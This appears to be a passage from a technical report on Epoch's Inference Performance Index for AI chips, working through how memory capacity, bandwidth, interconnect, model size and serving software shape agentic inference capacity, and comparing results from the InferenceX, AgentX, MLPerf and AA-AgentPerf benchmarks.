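Capacity, bandwidth and group size can together produce a much larger gap between chips than any one of them alone. For example, a model with a trillion weights stored at 4 bits takes up 500 GB, and with a cache as compact as Kimi K2.6's, each 142,000-token session takes up another 5 GB. An H100 can store 4-bit weights, although it has no 4-bit arithmetic. A server of eight H100s has 640 GB, which leaves room for 28 sessions, or 3.5 per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has room for about 4,000 sessions, or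 56 per chip, and its bandwidth allows about 44 per chip to be active at 35 tokens per second. That is nearly 13 times as many per chip as on the H100s, although the GB300 has only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed and 2.4 times the bandwidth.

That estimate leaves out the time spent sending data between chips, which Li's index accounts for. The links also limit how far an owner of H100s could close the gap by joining servers. Two joined servers could share one copy of the weights and hold 157 sessions, almost 10 per chip, but each chip would have to reach half of the others over a connection with a ninth of the bandwidth.

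## The Inference Performance Index: what goes into it and how it scores chips

The Inference Performance Index estimates how much inference work a chip can do as part of a particular system, given its arithmetic speed, its memory and its links to other chips. Scores are in GB300 equivalents, so a GB300 scores 1, and an H100 scores about 0.04. Like H100 equivalents, scores can be added up across a stock of hardware, so a data center with 100,000 H100s has about 4,000 GB300 equivalents of inference capacity. Measured by 8-bit arithmetic speed, the same H100s would match 40,000 GB300s.

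A score like this requires a fixed workload, and Nexithon Technologies reports that Epoch modeled agentic workloads. Its account covers the unit, the kind of workload and two comparisons between Nvidia systems. It omits Epoch's equations for combining the inputs, as well as the language model, number format, input length and output speed that Epoch assumed. It also has no scores for Google, Amazon, AMD or Huawei chips, no error ranges and no checks against benchmarks. The calculations in this section show how the inputs can interact, but their results are not Epoch scores.

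Li's report uses the terms concurrency for the batch size per chip, output speed for interactivity, and throughput for the number of tokens per second that each chip produces. During decode, they are related by

$$
\text{throughput} = \text{concurrency} \times \text{output speed}
$$

so a chip with 40 requests in progress at 35 tokens per second each produces 1,400. Because a larger batch slows each request down, every system has a whole curve of possible results, and a single score has to come from some rule for choosing a point on it, such as the highest throughput at an acceptable speed.

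### Splitting the factor of 25

The second comparison is between two ways of installing the same silicon. Nexithon Technologies rates the GB300 in its 72-chip rack at about 1.9 times the capacity per chip of the B300 in an eight-chip server, and attributes the difference to the number of chips linked together. The two chips are equal when measured in H100e. The index thus scores a chip together with the system around it, which addresses one of the main complaints about FLOP/s. It also means that scoring a chip from a sales record requires knowing which system it went into.

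If a GB300 is equivalent to 25 H100s or 1.9 B300s, a B300 is equivalent to about 13 H100s. Nvidia usually links H100s and B300s in groups of eight, and Epoch probably scored the H100 in its usual server. If so, the factor of 13 comes from the chip and its memory, and the remaining factor of 1.9 comes from the GB300's larger group. By this estimate, most of the improvement over the H100 would be there without the larger racks.

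Thirteen is still a surprising number, since the B300's largest lead over the H100 on any single specification is 7.6 times, for 4-bit arithmetic.

### From a specification to a result

A small calculation shows where such a number could come from. Suppose a group of $n$ chips shares one copy of a model whose weights take up $W$ gigabytes. Each agent session has a KV cache of $c$ gigabytes, and each user should receive $v$ tokens per second. If a chip has $M$ gigabytes of memory and reads $B$ gigabytes per second, the number of active sessions it can support is at most

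$$
\text{sessions per chip} = \frac{\min(M,\ B/v) - W/n}{c}
$$

$M$ is how much data the chip can store, and $B/v$ is how much it can read in the time allowed for one token. Subtracting the chip's share of the weights from the smaller of the two gives the amount left for caches. The formula leaves out arithmetic and communication, and it assumes that the active sessions together need all the weights at every step, which is nearly true of a mixture-of-experts model with a large batch.

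The trillion-weight model from the previous section has 500 GB of 4-bit weights and needs 5 GB of cache per session. At a target of 35 tokens per second on a server of eight H100s, the formula gives the same 3.5 sessions per chip as before, limited by memory capacity.

In a server of eight B300s, each chip holds 62.5 GB of weights, as an H100 does, but has 288 GB of memory. It can read only 229 GB of that in the time allowed, so bandwidth is the limit. Reading the weights leaves 166 GB per step for caches, enough for 33 sessions. The B300 has 3.6 times the H100's memory but supports 9.5 times as many sessions, because the weights fill most of the H100's memory and only about a fifth of the B300's. In the 72-chip rack, each GB300 holds only 7 GB of weights, so it supports 44 sessions.

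The calculation therefore gives a ratio of 9.5 where the index implies about 13, and 1.3 where the index gives 1.9. In practice, slower links would lower the H100's and B300's results and bring both ratios closer to the index. But arithmetic could move the ratios the other way, because a chip that serves more sessions also has to prefill more new input, and a cache as small as 5 GB usually requires compressed keys and values, which add computation to attention. If arithmetic limited the GB300 before bandwidth did, its lead would shrink back toward 2.5.

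### How much the answer depends on the model

The fixed cost of the weights makes any comparison of this kind very sensitive to the size of the model. Here is the same calculation for four sizes, with 4-bit weights and everything else unchanged:

| Weights in the model | Sessions per H100 | Sessions per B300 | Sessions per GB300 | GB300 ÷ H100 | GB300 ÷ B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 13.5 | 43 | 45 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
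| 500 billion | 9.8 | 39 | 45 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 trillion | 3.5 | 33 | 44 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 1.2 trillion | 1.0 | 31 | 44 | 44 | 1.4 |

*An illustration from memory capacity and bandwidth alone. These are not Epoch's scores.*

The GB300 column hardly changes as the model grows, so nearly all the change in its lead over the H100 comes from the H100 having less memory left. A lead of 25 would correspond to a model of about 1.14 trillion weights, but we can't infer Epoch's assumed model from that because the missing terms could easily shift the result.

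At 1.3 trillion weights, the model no longer fits on eight H100s. One could then give the H100 a score of zero or let its owner join two servers. In the second case, the formula gives almost 8 sessions per H100, and the GB300's lead drops from 44 to below 6. The lead drops that far because the formula ignores the slow connection between the servers, and a realistic penalty for it would raise the lead again. So the ratio between two chip generations can depend as much on the rule for grouping older chips as on the choice of model.

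Published comparisons show a similar dependence. According to Nvidia's figures for SemiAnalysis' AgentX benchmark, the GB300 rack produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as an eight-chip H200 server on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, and up to 80 times as much on Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. At 4 bits per weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro occupies 800 GB of the H200 server's 1,128 GB of memory, while Kimi K3 needs 1.4 TB and therefore at least two servers. Nvidia's ratios are a vendor's best cases and measure output per unit of power instead of per chip, but marketing alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference between two models on the same pair of systems.

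The number format matters for much the same reason. With 8-bit weights, a trillion-weight model takes a terabyte of memory, which fits easily in eight B300s but not in eight H100s. An index that assumed 8-bit weights would favor the newer chips for their memory, while one that assumed 4-bit weights would favor them mainly for their 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks. Models keep getting larger, but companies can store them in fewer bits, which partly offsets the growth. A fixed assumption about model size or number format will probably become outdated.

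### Speed targets and other workloads

The comparison between the rack and the server depends on the required output speed. At a faster target, a chip has less time per token, and reading its share of the weights takes up more of it. For the trillion-weight model, the formula puts the GB300's lead over the B300 at a factor of 1.3 at 35 tokens per second, 1.6 at 50 and 2.1 at 70. The reported 1.9 could therefore reflect a target in the sixties, or a lower target combined with time spent on communication, and the ratio alone isn't enough to tell which.

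Measured throughput also falls steeply as speed per user rises. On GLM 5.3, a model with 744 billion weights, SemiAnalysis measured 15,727 tokens per second per chip from the GB300 rack when each user received 152 tokens per second. At 274 per user, throughput fell to 3,637 per chip, so an 80% increase in speed reduced throughput by more than three quarters. There was no H200 measurement at either speed for comparison. An older chip may be unable to reach a demanding speed target at any batch size, in which case a ratio between generations has no meaning.

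A chip's advantage also depends on the kind of request. Agents reuse most of their input, so their requests depend heavily on memory. Summarizing long documents that the model hasn't seen before requires prefilling every token, so the GB300's advantage over the H100 should be closer to the ratio of their arithmetic speeds, which is between 2.5 and 7.6 depending on the number format. The published factor of 25 applies to agentic workloads, not to inference in general. The same is true of Li's growth estimate of 18 November, whose longer title refers to "agentic inference capacity".

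Epoch chose this restriction with good reason. If agents now account for most production inference, as SemiAnalysis argue, an average over all kinds of requests would describe few of them well. But the share of agentic requests differs between companies and presumably between countries, so two owners with the same number of GB300 equivalents could have quite different capacity for the work they do.

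### The inputs for other makers' chips

The table below compares the main inputs for a wider set of chips. The figures come from the makers' published specifications, except for the 8-bit speeds of the Amazon, Google and Huawei chips, which come from Epoch's older count. The first three columns of figures are multiples of the H100's values.

| Chip | 8-bit speed (H100e) | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Chips in one fast-linked group |
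|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 72 |
| AMD MI355X | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 8 |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 9,216 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 64 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 384 |

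*An illustration of the inputs. These are not Epoch's scores.*

The simplest comparison is between the H100 and H200, which have the same value in H100e. With the trillion-weight model, though, an H200 has room and bandwidth for about 15 sessions, compared with 3.5 for an H100. An index that accounts for memory should therefore give them clearly different scores, but Nvidia's financial reports combine their sales, which makes it hard to count each chip separately. The older compute count could ignore the split because both chips had the same value. For an earlier count of memory bandwidth, Epoch AI modeled the changeover from the H100 to the H200 as an S-shaped curve through six public data points.

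The H20 shows why memory can't replace FLOP/s either. By memory alone, it would support nearly twice as many sessions as an H100, but each session also brings new input to process. Suppose the model uses 32 billion of its trillion weights for each token. Prefilling the 7,100 new tokens in a typical agent request then takes 454 trillion operations before counting attention, or 1.5 seconds on an H20 at peak speed and 0.23 seconds on an H100. An H20 with 6.7 sessions, each sending a new request every 13 seconds, would spend 10 of those 13 seconds on prefill, leaving only about 3 seconds for attention and writing output. A sensible index would rate the H20 well above its 0.15 H100e, but probably not as high as a rating based on memory alone.

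Trainium2 and the Ascend 910C have a milder version of the same profile, with less arithmetic performance than an H100 but more memory. Both also come in larger linked groups. Compared with the H100, they would probably score higher on agentic inference than they do in H100e. That probably wouldn't hold against the GB300, which leads them on all three chip specifications. Switching from H100e to a measure of agentic inference could therefore raise Huawei's standing relative to old Nvidia chips and lower it relative to new ones.

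The MI355X and the B300 have identical figures throughout the table, so an index built on these inputs would have almost no basis for telling them apart. If the two perform differently in practice, the cause is something outside their main specifications, and software is the obvious candidate.

The last column needs the most caution. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack, switches connect every chip to every other at full speed. Google links each TPUv7 directly to only a few neighbors in a grid, so data for a distant chip has to pass through others on the way. A group of 9,216 chips is useful for training, but a language model won't necessarily run well when spread over thousands of them. Group size alone would favor Google far too much, so a performance model has to represent the layout of the links, their bandwidth and their delays to include the interconnect properly.

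Google designed its newer TPU 8i specifically for inference, and its memory capacity and bandwidth are similar to the GB300's. Huxiu's *AI推理芯片市场碎片化* (2026), an article on a Chinese business and technology site, lists 288 GB of HBM and 8,601 GB/s of bandwidth, against 288 GB and 8,000 GB/s for the GB300. It also describes more memory on the chip itself, a network layout that reduces delays, and a dedicated unit for combining results across chips. A comparison of arithmetic and HBM would not capture those last three features.

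Gaps in Epoch's hardware database matter more for an index with more inputs. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* explains that the researchers fill in specifications from datasheets and often leave columns empty where a maker has published nothing. A count of 8-bit operations needs one of those columns, while an index that also needs memory and interconnect figures requires estimates in more places. The chips with the poorest documentation also tend to be the ones whose capacity outsiders most want to know.

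### Chips that keep the model in on-chip memory

Cerebras, like Groq, builds its chips around on-chip memory, and *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* warns that HBM figures are little help in predicting how such designs scale. An index could use on-chip memory instead, but dividing by the number of chips would then be a problem.

Groq's earlier chips have about 230 megabytes of memory each, so it would take more than 2,100 of them to hold the 500 GB of weights in the trillion-weight model, and 22 more for each 142,000-token session. The whole system might answer a single user faster than any rack of GB300s, yet its capacity per chip would be tiny. That figure would accurately reflect how many agents one chip can serve, but it would be little help in deciding whether to buy the system, because the chips also differ in price and power consumption.

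Cerebras has the opposite problem, since it makes a single processor from an entire silicon wafer. Huxiu reports that the processor has four trillion transistors and a speed of 125 quadrillion operations per second. Much of the communication that other systems send over links stays within the wafer, so comparing the processor with one GB300 is not very informative. Comparisons per rack, per kilowatt or per dollar would be fairer for both companies.

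Systems that combine different kinds of chips are even harder to score. Huxiu reports that Nvidia, which has acquired Groq, plans to combine Groq's processors with its own Rubin chips, so that one provides a large memory and the other speed. Intel and the chip company SambaNova propose a similar division, with graphics chips for prefill, SambaNova's processors for decode and ordinary processors to run the agents' tools. A chip that only performs decode can't serve a request by itself, so it has no inference capacity of its own as the index defines it. One could score the combined system and divide the result among its parts, but any division would be somewhat arbitrary.

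These cases have mattered little so far for estimates of world capacity. The chip-sales data that Li combined with the index covers the flagship chips of Amazon, AMD, Cambricon, Google, Huawei and Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, and Cerebras is not on the list. If Nvidia sells large numbers of Groq processors alongside Rubin, how to score them will matter more.

### Software, storage and the use of a single number

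An index of hardware has to assume how well software uses the chips, and this can make a large difference. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026), published two days after the index, describes using the company's optimization system, Maxwell, to tune the software that runs DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s. It reports three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. On the AgentX benchmark, the tuned B200s were faster than every comparable published GB300 setup. doubleAI is reporting on its own product, and the same tuning would presumably speed up GB300s as well. Still, the result is evidence that published results can fall far short of what a chip can do, so they are an imperfect standard for judging the index.

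According to Google Cloud's documentation, if a model runs more slowly on a chip than the roofline predicts, the software probably needs more work, such as a different way of dividing the model among the chips. On this view, a score from specifications estimates what well-tuned hardware could do, while a benchmark records what one team had achieved by a certain date. The specification-based score is arguably better for counting the world's capacity, because the software for chips that companies have already bought can still improve, but it is clearly worse for a buyer who needs to serve customers next month.

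Nexithon Technologies suggests that workload, memory and serving software now contribute as much to inference capacity as the chips' arithmetic does. That may be true of the industry, but if each system keeps one fixed score, the index can grow only when companies install more or better hardware. It would not include a software improvement like doubleAI's, so actual capacity could have grown faster than Li's estimate.

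Equipment outside the chips can also have a large effect. WEKA, a storage company, and Nebius, a cloud provider, ran the same eight-chip B300 server with and without a shared store of flash memory for KV caches. Nexithon Technologies report that the server produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per chip-hour with the store, a bigger difference than the one between the B300 server and the GB300 rack in the index. The high rate of cache reuse in agentic workloads partly depends on such equipment, so using a high rate in an index means assuming, in effect, that owners have somewhere to keep the caches.

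Some researchers reject single scores for reasons like these. EPCC, the supercomputing center at the University of Edinburgh, helped develop a benchmark called TEAS that reports cost, speed and accuracy separately. EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026) quotes the research team as writing that "the cheapest chip and the fastest are rarely the same". The benchmark runs agentic tasks at their natural lengths and includes the time a model spends waiting for tools, which run on ordinary processors. If an agent spends half its time waiting for tools, a faster AI chip can shorten only the other half.

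That is a strong argument against using the index to choose hardware. It is a weaker one against Epoch's purpose, because nobody can add up a country's AI chips from a map of trade-offs. Epoch could modestly improve the index by publishing separate totals for several models, workloads and speeds. Readers could then largely ignore the choice of assumptions when the same country or company had more capacity in every total, and could see which assumption mattered when the result changed.

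## Benchmarks: what chips achieve when they are run

A benchmark runs a model on a chip and measures the output, so the result includes effects that Epoch has to assume or ignore in its index, above all software quality. But the result applies only to the model, number format and software version tested, and a few weeks of programming can change it.

### How the main benchmarks work

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, which tests publicly downloadable models on real hardware with serving programs such as vLLM, SGLang and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. Its older tests send each system unrelated requests of a fixed length, for example 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, every result links to a public log and the script that produced it, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat the run.

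AgentX, which SemiAnalysis added in August 2026, replays recorded sessions of coding agents. The company's staff used a program to record their own agents' traffic and collected over 8,000 sessions, at a cost of more than 3 million dollars in tokens. Quilici and colleagues drew the 393 sessions of the first test set from this collection. To protect privacy, the published data replaces each block of 64 tokens with a code, and the replay fills the blocks with synthetic text. Prompts that began identically in the original sessions still do in the replay, so a system can reuse its KV cache as it could have originally. The replay also keeps the pauses while an agent runs its tools (median 3.8 seconds) and the subagents, helpers with their own context, which appear in 44% of the sessions.

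The tester chooses how many sessions to run at once, then repeats the run with more. AgentX fixes the output lengths and the recorded pauses, and it puts a unique marker at the start of each replay so that a session can't reuse caches left by an earlier one. The tester can choose the software, the number format and how to divide the model among chips. Caches may overflow into ordinary server memory, but not yet onto flash drives, so AgentX can't show the benefit of a store like the one WEKA and Nebius tested. According to Nexithon Technologies, that store raised the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%.

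Synthetic text causes a problem for speculative decoding because the small drafting model never learned to predict it. SemiAnalysis gets around this by forcing the serving program to accept a set number of drafted tokens. This treats all systems alike, but the measured speed then depends partly on that assumed number.

Many of InferenceX's supporters have a stake in the results, including Nvidia, AMD, Google and OpenAI, which all have chips in the rankings. On SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX™ supporters*, Google welcomes benchmarks that "highlight the cost efficiency and interactivity of Google TPUs". Nvidia also maintains AIPerf, the program that generates the AgentX traffic, but SemiAnalysis keeps its own version to stay independent of Nvidia. The scripts are public and several rival chipmakers are watching, so it would be hard to favor one of them unnoticed.

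Artificial Analysis, a testing company, released AA-AgentPerf in June 2026. It measures how many agents a system can serve at the same time, rather than how many tokens it produces. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GB300 is 20 Times Faster Than Hopper* explains that the test also uses real coding sessions under continuous load and bases its speed requirements on what the market offers. Artificial Analysis allows cache reuse, speculative decoding and separate chips for prefill and decode, as commercial providers do, and checks the accuracy of the output so that nobody can gain speed by degrading the answers. In the best-known result from the first round, Nvidia's GB300 rack runs up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200. Nvidia selected this benchmark result for its own announcement.

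MLPerf Inference is the oldest of the three. The industry consortium MLCommons sets the models and rules, and hardware makers and their partners submit results. Version 6.1, released on 16 September 2026, added tests of agents and of systems that look up documents before answering, according to *AI Hardware Benchmarks That Beat Peak FLOPS* (Hart, 2026). The technology site The Decoder reported that in the spring 2026 round, nine partners submitted results on AMD hardware that were within 4% of AMD's own. This is good evidence that others can repeat a maker's results with the same tuned software. But each company decides what to enter. Intel, for example, submitted workstation chips but did not enter the data center contest. MLPerf therefore provides little information about chips whose makers expect to lose.

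### Why one pair of chips gives many ratios

In November 2026, MLCommons also published the first results of MLPerf Endpoints, which measures a system at many levels of load. The results for Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack, show the trade-off between total output and speed per user:

| Requests at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per user | Wait for first token (90% of requests) |
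|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | up to 0.2 s |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | up to 9.2 s |

Total output is 61 times as high at the heavier load, but a provider that needs 35 tokens per second per user can't run at that load. Nexithon Technologies recommends comparing systems by goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every speed target. As the load grows, throughput can keep rising after goodput starts to fall.

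The ratio between two chips' performance curves depends on the speed per user at which they are compared. The following results are for DeepSeek V4 Pro with 4-bit weights, 8,000 tokens of input, 1,000 tokens of output and speculative decoding. SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Overview* gives the figures at 75 tokens per second per user, and SemiAnalysis gives the same comparison at 100.

| Speed per user | B200 | B300 | AMD MI355X | B300 ÷ B200 | B300 ÷ MI355X |
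|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 255 | 247 | 91 | 0.97 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 117 | 193 | 57 | 1.65 | 3.4 |

*Output tokens per second per chip, best software for each chip as of 22 July 2026. The B200 ran TensorRT-LLM and the B300 ran SGLang, both in June. The MI355X ran AMD's ATOM in June for the first row and SGLang in July for the second.*

Raising the speed per user from 75 to 100 tokens per second cuts the B200's throughput by more than half but the B300's by only 22%, so the B300 goes from having no advantage to being 65% ahead. Some of this comes from the different software, but the pattern is common. The older or smaller system reaches its limit at a lower speed, and near that limit the ratio between the two systems' throughputs can become arbitrarily large.

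An "up to" figure usually describes that part of the curve. According to IT-Online, Nvidia used InferenceX data to credit the GB300 rack with up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt and a cost per token 35 times lower. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) then reported that, in Nvidia's own measurements, Vera Rubin had up to 30 times the GB300 rack's throughput per megawatt and, again, a cost per token 35 times lower. The two cost figures can't be multiplied to conclude that a token is 1,225 times as cheap on Vera Rubin as on Hopper, because each is a maximum for a particular model at a particular point on the curve.

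The choice of speed measure matters too. Interactivity counts only the time after the first token has appeared. SemiAnalysis has an experimental alternative that includes the wait:

$$
\text{normalized speed} = \frac{n}{T + n\,t}
$$

Here $n$ is the number of output tokens, $T$ is the wait for the first token and $t$ is the time per token after that. If a system writes 100 tokens per second after the wait, a typical agent request with 444 output tokens has a normalized speed of 96 tokens per second with a 0.2-second wait and 47 with a 5-second wait. Agents produce short outputs, so a long wait lowers their normalized speed more than it would for a long essay.

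The ranking of Nvidia and AMD on GLM 5.3 depends on the software and the measure. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* reports that when both use SGLang, Nvidia is up to five times cheaper per token than AMD at 150 tokens per second per user. Quilici and colleagues note that with a gap this large, AMD's chips would cost more per token even if they were free, because the owner would still have to pay for power and hosting. But when AMD used ATOM and the comparison used normalized speed, AMD's MI355X beat Nvidia's GB300 rack on part of the curve. SemiAnalysis advise checking such a result against the separate curves for interactivity and first-token wait before buying.

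### More memory with the same arithmetic

The H100 and H200 have the same rated arithmetic speed but different memory, so any measure that includes memory predicts a difference between them that FLOP/s does not.

Alpha One Index's *AI Inference Benchmark Index* lists two results for Llama 2 70B that Nvidia submitted to MLPerf Inference 4.1, a 2024 round. A server with eight H100s completed 84.2 requests per second, and one with eight H200s completed 118.5, or 1.41 times as many. Both ran the "offline" test, which favors large batches because all requests are available from the start and nobody waits for an individual answer.

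The result, 1.41, is very close to the ratio of the two chips' bandwidths, 1.43, but that doesn't prove bandwidth was the only cause, because memory capacity also changed. Prefill is limited by arithmetic, so it would bring the ratio closer to 1, while larger batches in the H200's extra memory would raise it. Several combinations of these effects could produce 1.41. The result is much harder to explain with FLOP/s alone.

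The gap between the H100 and H200 is much smaller in guidance from Amazon's cloud business, as reproduced by Nexithon Technologies. An H100 has about 3.5 times the throughput of Nvidia's small L4 chip and an H200 about 3.8 times, so the H200 leads by only 9%. Models that run on an L4 have to be fairly small, which leaves an H100 plenty of memory for its batch. DeepSeek V4 Pro is much larger. It takes up 800 GB at 4 bits, more than eight H100s can hold. H200 servers can run it, and in SemiAnalysis' August tests with SGLang they were competitive with B200s per dollar at light load. At heavy load, the H200 servers ran out of HBM and fell far behind. The previous section's calculation for a trillion-weight model gave the H200 more than four times as many agent sessions as the H100. Testing both chips directly on a model of that size would show how much of that gap is real.

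#### B200 against B300

The effect of memory capacity is easier to isolate by comparing the B200 and B300. Both come in eight-chip servers and have the same bandwidth and nearly the same 8-bit speed, but the B300 has 50% more HBM. The B300 also has faster 4-bit arithmetic, which complicates comparisons of output speed but doesn't affect how much data fits in memory.

When Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on both with vLLM, the B300 server had room in HBM for about 43 million tokens of KV cache and the B200 server for about 22 million. Half as much memory again held nearly twice as many tokens, because the weights take up the same space on either server. At a nominal 192 GB per B200 and 288 GB per B300,

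$$
\frac{8 \times 288 - 800}{8 \times 192 - 800} = \frac{1{,}504}{736} \approx 2.04
$$

and the measured ratio is 1.95. So the fixed cost of the weights, which did so much of the work in the previous section's calculations, appears almost exactly as expected on real machines.

The effect on output was smaller. With 384 agent sessions, the B300 server had 91% of its input cached in HBM. With 196 sessions, the B200 server had only 73% cached there, but it loaded nearly another 20% from ordinary server memory. The two performed about equally per dollar, though the B300 could reach a higher maximum. A calculation that treats HBM capacity as a hard limit will therefore exaggerate the gap between chips whenever the cache can move to cheaper memory. Reloading a cache is usually worthwhile. In a test with AMD's ATOM, reloading 32,000 tokens from server memory took 0.32 seconds, compared with about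 2.5 seconds to recompute them.

### Eight linked chips or 72

The B200 and GB200 use nearly the same silicon, but Nvidia links B200s in groups of eight and GB200s in racks of 72. The GB200 is rated slightly faster, at 2.5 H100e compared with 2.3 for the B200. GB200 racks also use Nvidia's own CPUs and cost more per chip. The index puts the GB300 ahead of the B300 by a factor of 1.9. If links between chips matter as much as that implies, the GB200 should clearly outperform the B200 on large models.

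Using a rack does seem to help on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights. Nvidia's most competitive results on this model came from the two racks, both of which ran prefill and decode on separate groups of chips. Some of the GB300 setups spread decode over 32 chips, which an eight-chip server can't do without using slower connections.

MiniMax M3, with about 430 billion weights, gives the opposite result. In August 2026, B200 and B300 servers beat both racks on throughput per dollar. The best setup was a B300 server running TensorRT-LLM with the model split between two chips. Even at 8 bits per weight, M3 takes up about 430 GB, which fits in the 576 GB of two B300 chips, so there was little reason to spread it further. For models of up to 500 billion weights, the previous section's formula gave the rack an advantage of only about 10%, which the rack's higher price would easily cancel.

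Software also contributed to the result. Nvidia's Dynamo, the program that sends each request to the chips holding its history, became a bottleneck on the racks, and nobody had yet written well-tuned routines for running M3 across many chips. Quilici and colleagues expect the racks' performance to improve.

In a third comparison, from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs*, the GB200 rack was 69% cheaper than the B200, or about three times as cost-effective, on one model at 4 bits and 50 tokens per second per user. But the B300, in ordinary eight-chip servers, was 68% cheaper than the B200 on the same model. The GB200 and B300 both ran Dynamo with SGLang. If the rack's 72-chip links were the main reason for the saving, the B300 should not have matched it, so better software or a weak B200 result probably explains a good part of the saving.

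Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is too large for one B200 server. Operators had to split it between servers in a pipeline, and until shortly before the August results, vLLM could not combine a pipeline with speculative decoding. Both the split and the missing software feature contributed to the B200's very poor results, but the totals don't show how much each mattered. An MI355X server has 50% more memory than a B200 server, so it can hold the whole model. With ATOM, it beat even the GB300 rack running vLLM on performance per dollar for requests that took between 40 and 60 seconds from start to finish.

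### The same chip with new software

Software updates give the cleanest before-and-after comparisons because the chip stays the same. Hart (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell Cuts AI Inference Costs 35x Per Token*, reports that TensorRT-LLM and Dynamo reduced the cost of running GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, on Blackwell chips from 11 cents to 2 cents per million tokens within two months of launch. This 5.5-fold reduction is more than twice the gap in peak 8-bit speed between the H100 and the GB300. Early software for a new chip tends to be poor, so gains this large don't continue for long.

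AgentX led to more than 70 proposed changes to open-source serving software in its first months. Some had large effects:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| vLLM keeps DeepSeek V4 caches in server memory instead of recomputing them | 82% more output |
| SGLang stops compiling a new routine for each input length | 27% more output at 384 sessions, 36% shorter wait for the first token |
| SGLang forces decode steps between prefills, on DeepSeek V4 Pro | 141% more output, but the median first-token wait rises from 36.5 to 59 seconds |
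| ATOM keeps parts of the cache that it used to discard | cache reuse rises from 5.6% to 96% at 48 sessions |
| ATOM runs prefill as a pipeline, on GLM 5.2 at heavy load | twice the output, median first-token wait falls from 28.6 to 8.7 seconds |

These gains come from different setups, so they can't be multiplied together. Some also trade one kind of speed for another. A median wait of 59 seconds far exceeds the 5-to-10-second limit that Quilici and colleagues consider reasonable for a live service.

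Software updates can also change a ranking. Until 21 August 2026, the MI355X with SGLang matched the B200 with vLLM in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Then improvements to vLLM from Nvidia and the software company Inferact put the B200 ahead. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* notes that AMD's disadvantage is largest at high throughput. The MI355X has 1.5 times the B200's memory, which should help most at high throughput, but AMD's routines for spreading the model's experts over several chips still needed work.

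Benchmarks of new models tend to exaggerate how far older chips have fallen behind, because programmers mostly tune new models for new chips. Kimi K3 runs badly on Hopper chips partly because nobody has written the tuned routines it needs there. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* contrasts this with DeepSeek R1, an older model that ran well on Hopper for years after engineers had put sustained effort into it. An owner of 100,000 H100s has a strong reason to write the missing routines, or to run models that suit the chips better.

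The tuning can be specific to one model and one chip, as when doubleAI rewrote the software for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on B200s. Besides the higher peak throughput, doubleAI reports that each user got twice the speed they would with vLLM when more than a hundred agents were active.

InferenceX and AA-AgentPerf both include accuracy checks because fast software can give wrong answers. For example, a fault in SGLang put cached data in the wrong place when prefill and decode ran on differently divided groups of chips. In a check with 128 questions about a long shared text, the system answered 2 correctly before the repair and all 128 afterwards. The faulty version would still have scored well on a test of speed alone.

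### Trainium3, Jalapeño and other designs

*AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 27 November 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3, running vLLM on AgentX, had better performance per dollar than every other accelerator except Nvidia's Vera Rubin at every output speed plotted. Its time to first token still needed improvement.

The dollars here are total cost of ownership, which includes purchase price, power and hosting. Amazon designs Trainium3 and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on it, so the chip could produce more per dollar than a GB300 while producing much less per chip. The result is therefore useful for choosing hardware, but it doesn't show how many GB300 equivalents one Trainium3 should count for.

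Chen and colleagues argue that price is only part of the explanation. In their tests of individual chip functions, Trainium3 reached its peak memory bandwidth even when it moved data in small pieces, which Nvidia's chips could not do. If that is right, two chips with the same rated bandwidth can differ in how much of it a model can use, and an index based on ratings would not show the difference. The article discloses that Amazon's engineers, including Trainium's chief architect, explained the design to SemiAnalysis and helped validate the experiments. Their help probably made the tests more accurate, but it also gave Amazon a chance to correct mistakes that hurt its chip, and competitors may not have had that chance.

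OpenAI's inference chip, Jalapeño, attracted attention in late August 2026. The Chinese trade press took its benchmark results as a possible sign that inference hardware was splitting away from GPUs, as in Leiphone's *Jalapeño 跑分炸场，GPU 推理路线开始分裂？*. OpenAI's own figures for the chip should carry the same weight as Nvidia's for Vera Rubin, since both come from the maker. InferenceX now covers Jalapeño, and its results are better evidence because the model and settings are public. Still, repeating the test requires access to the chip, which probably means OpenAI's cooperation.

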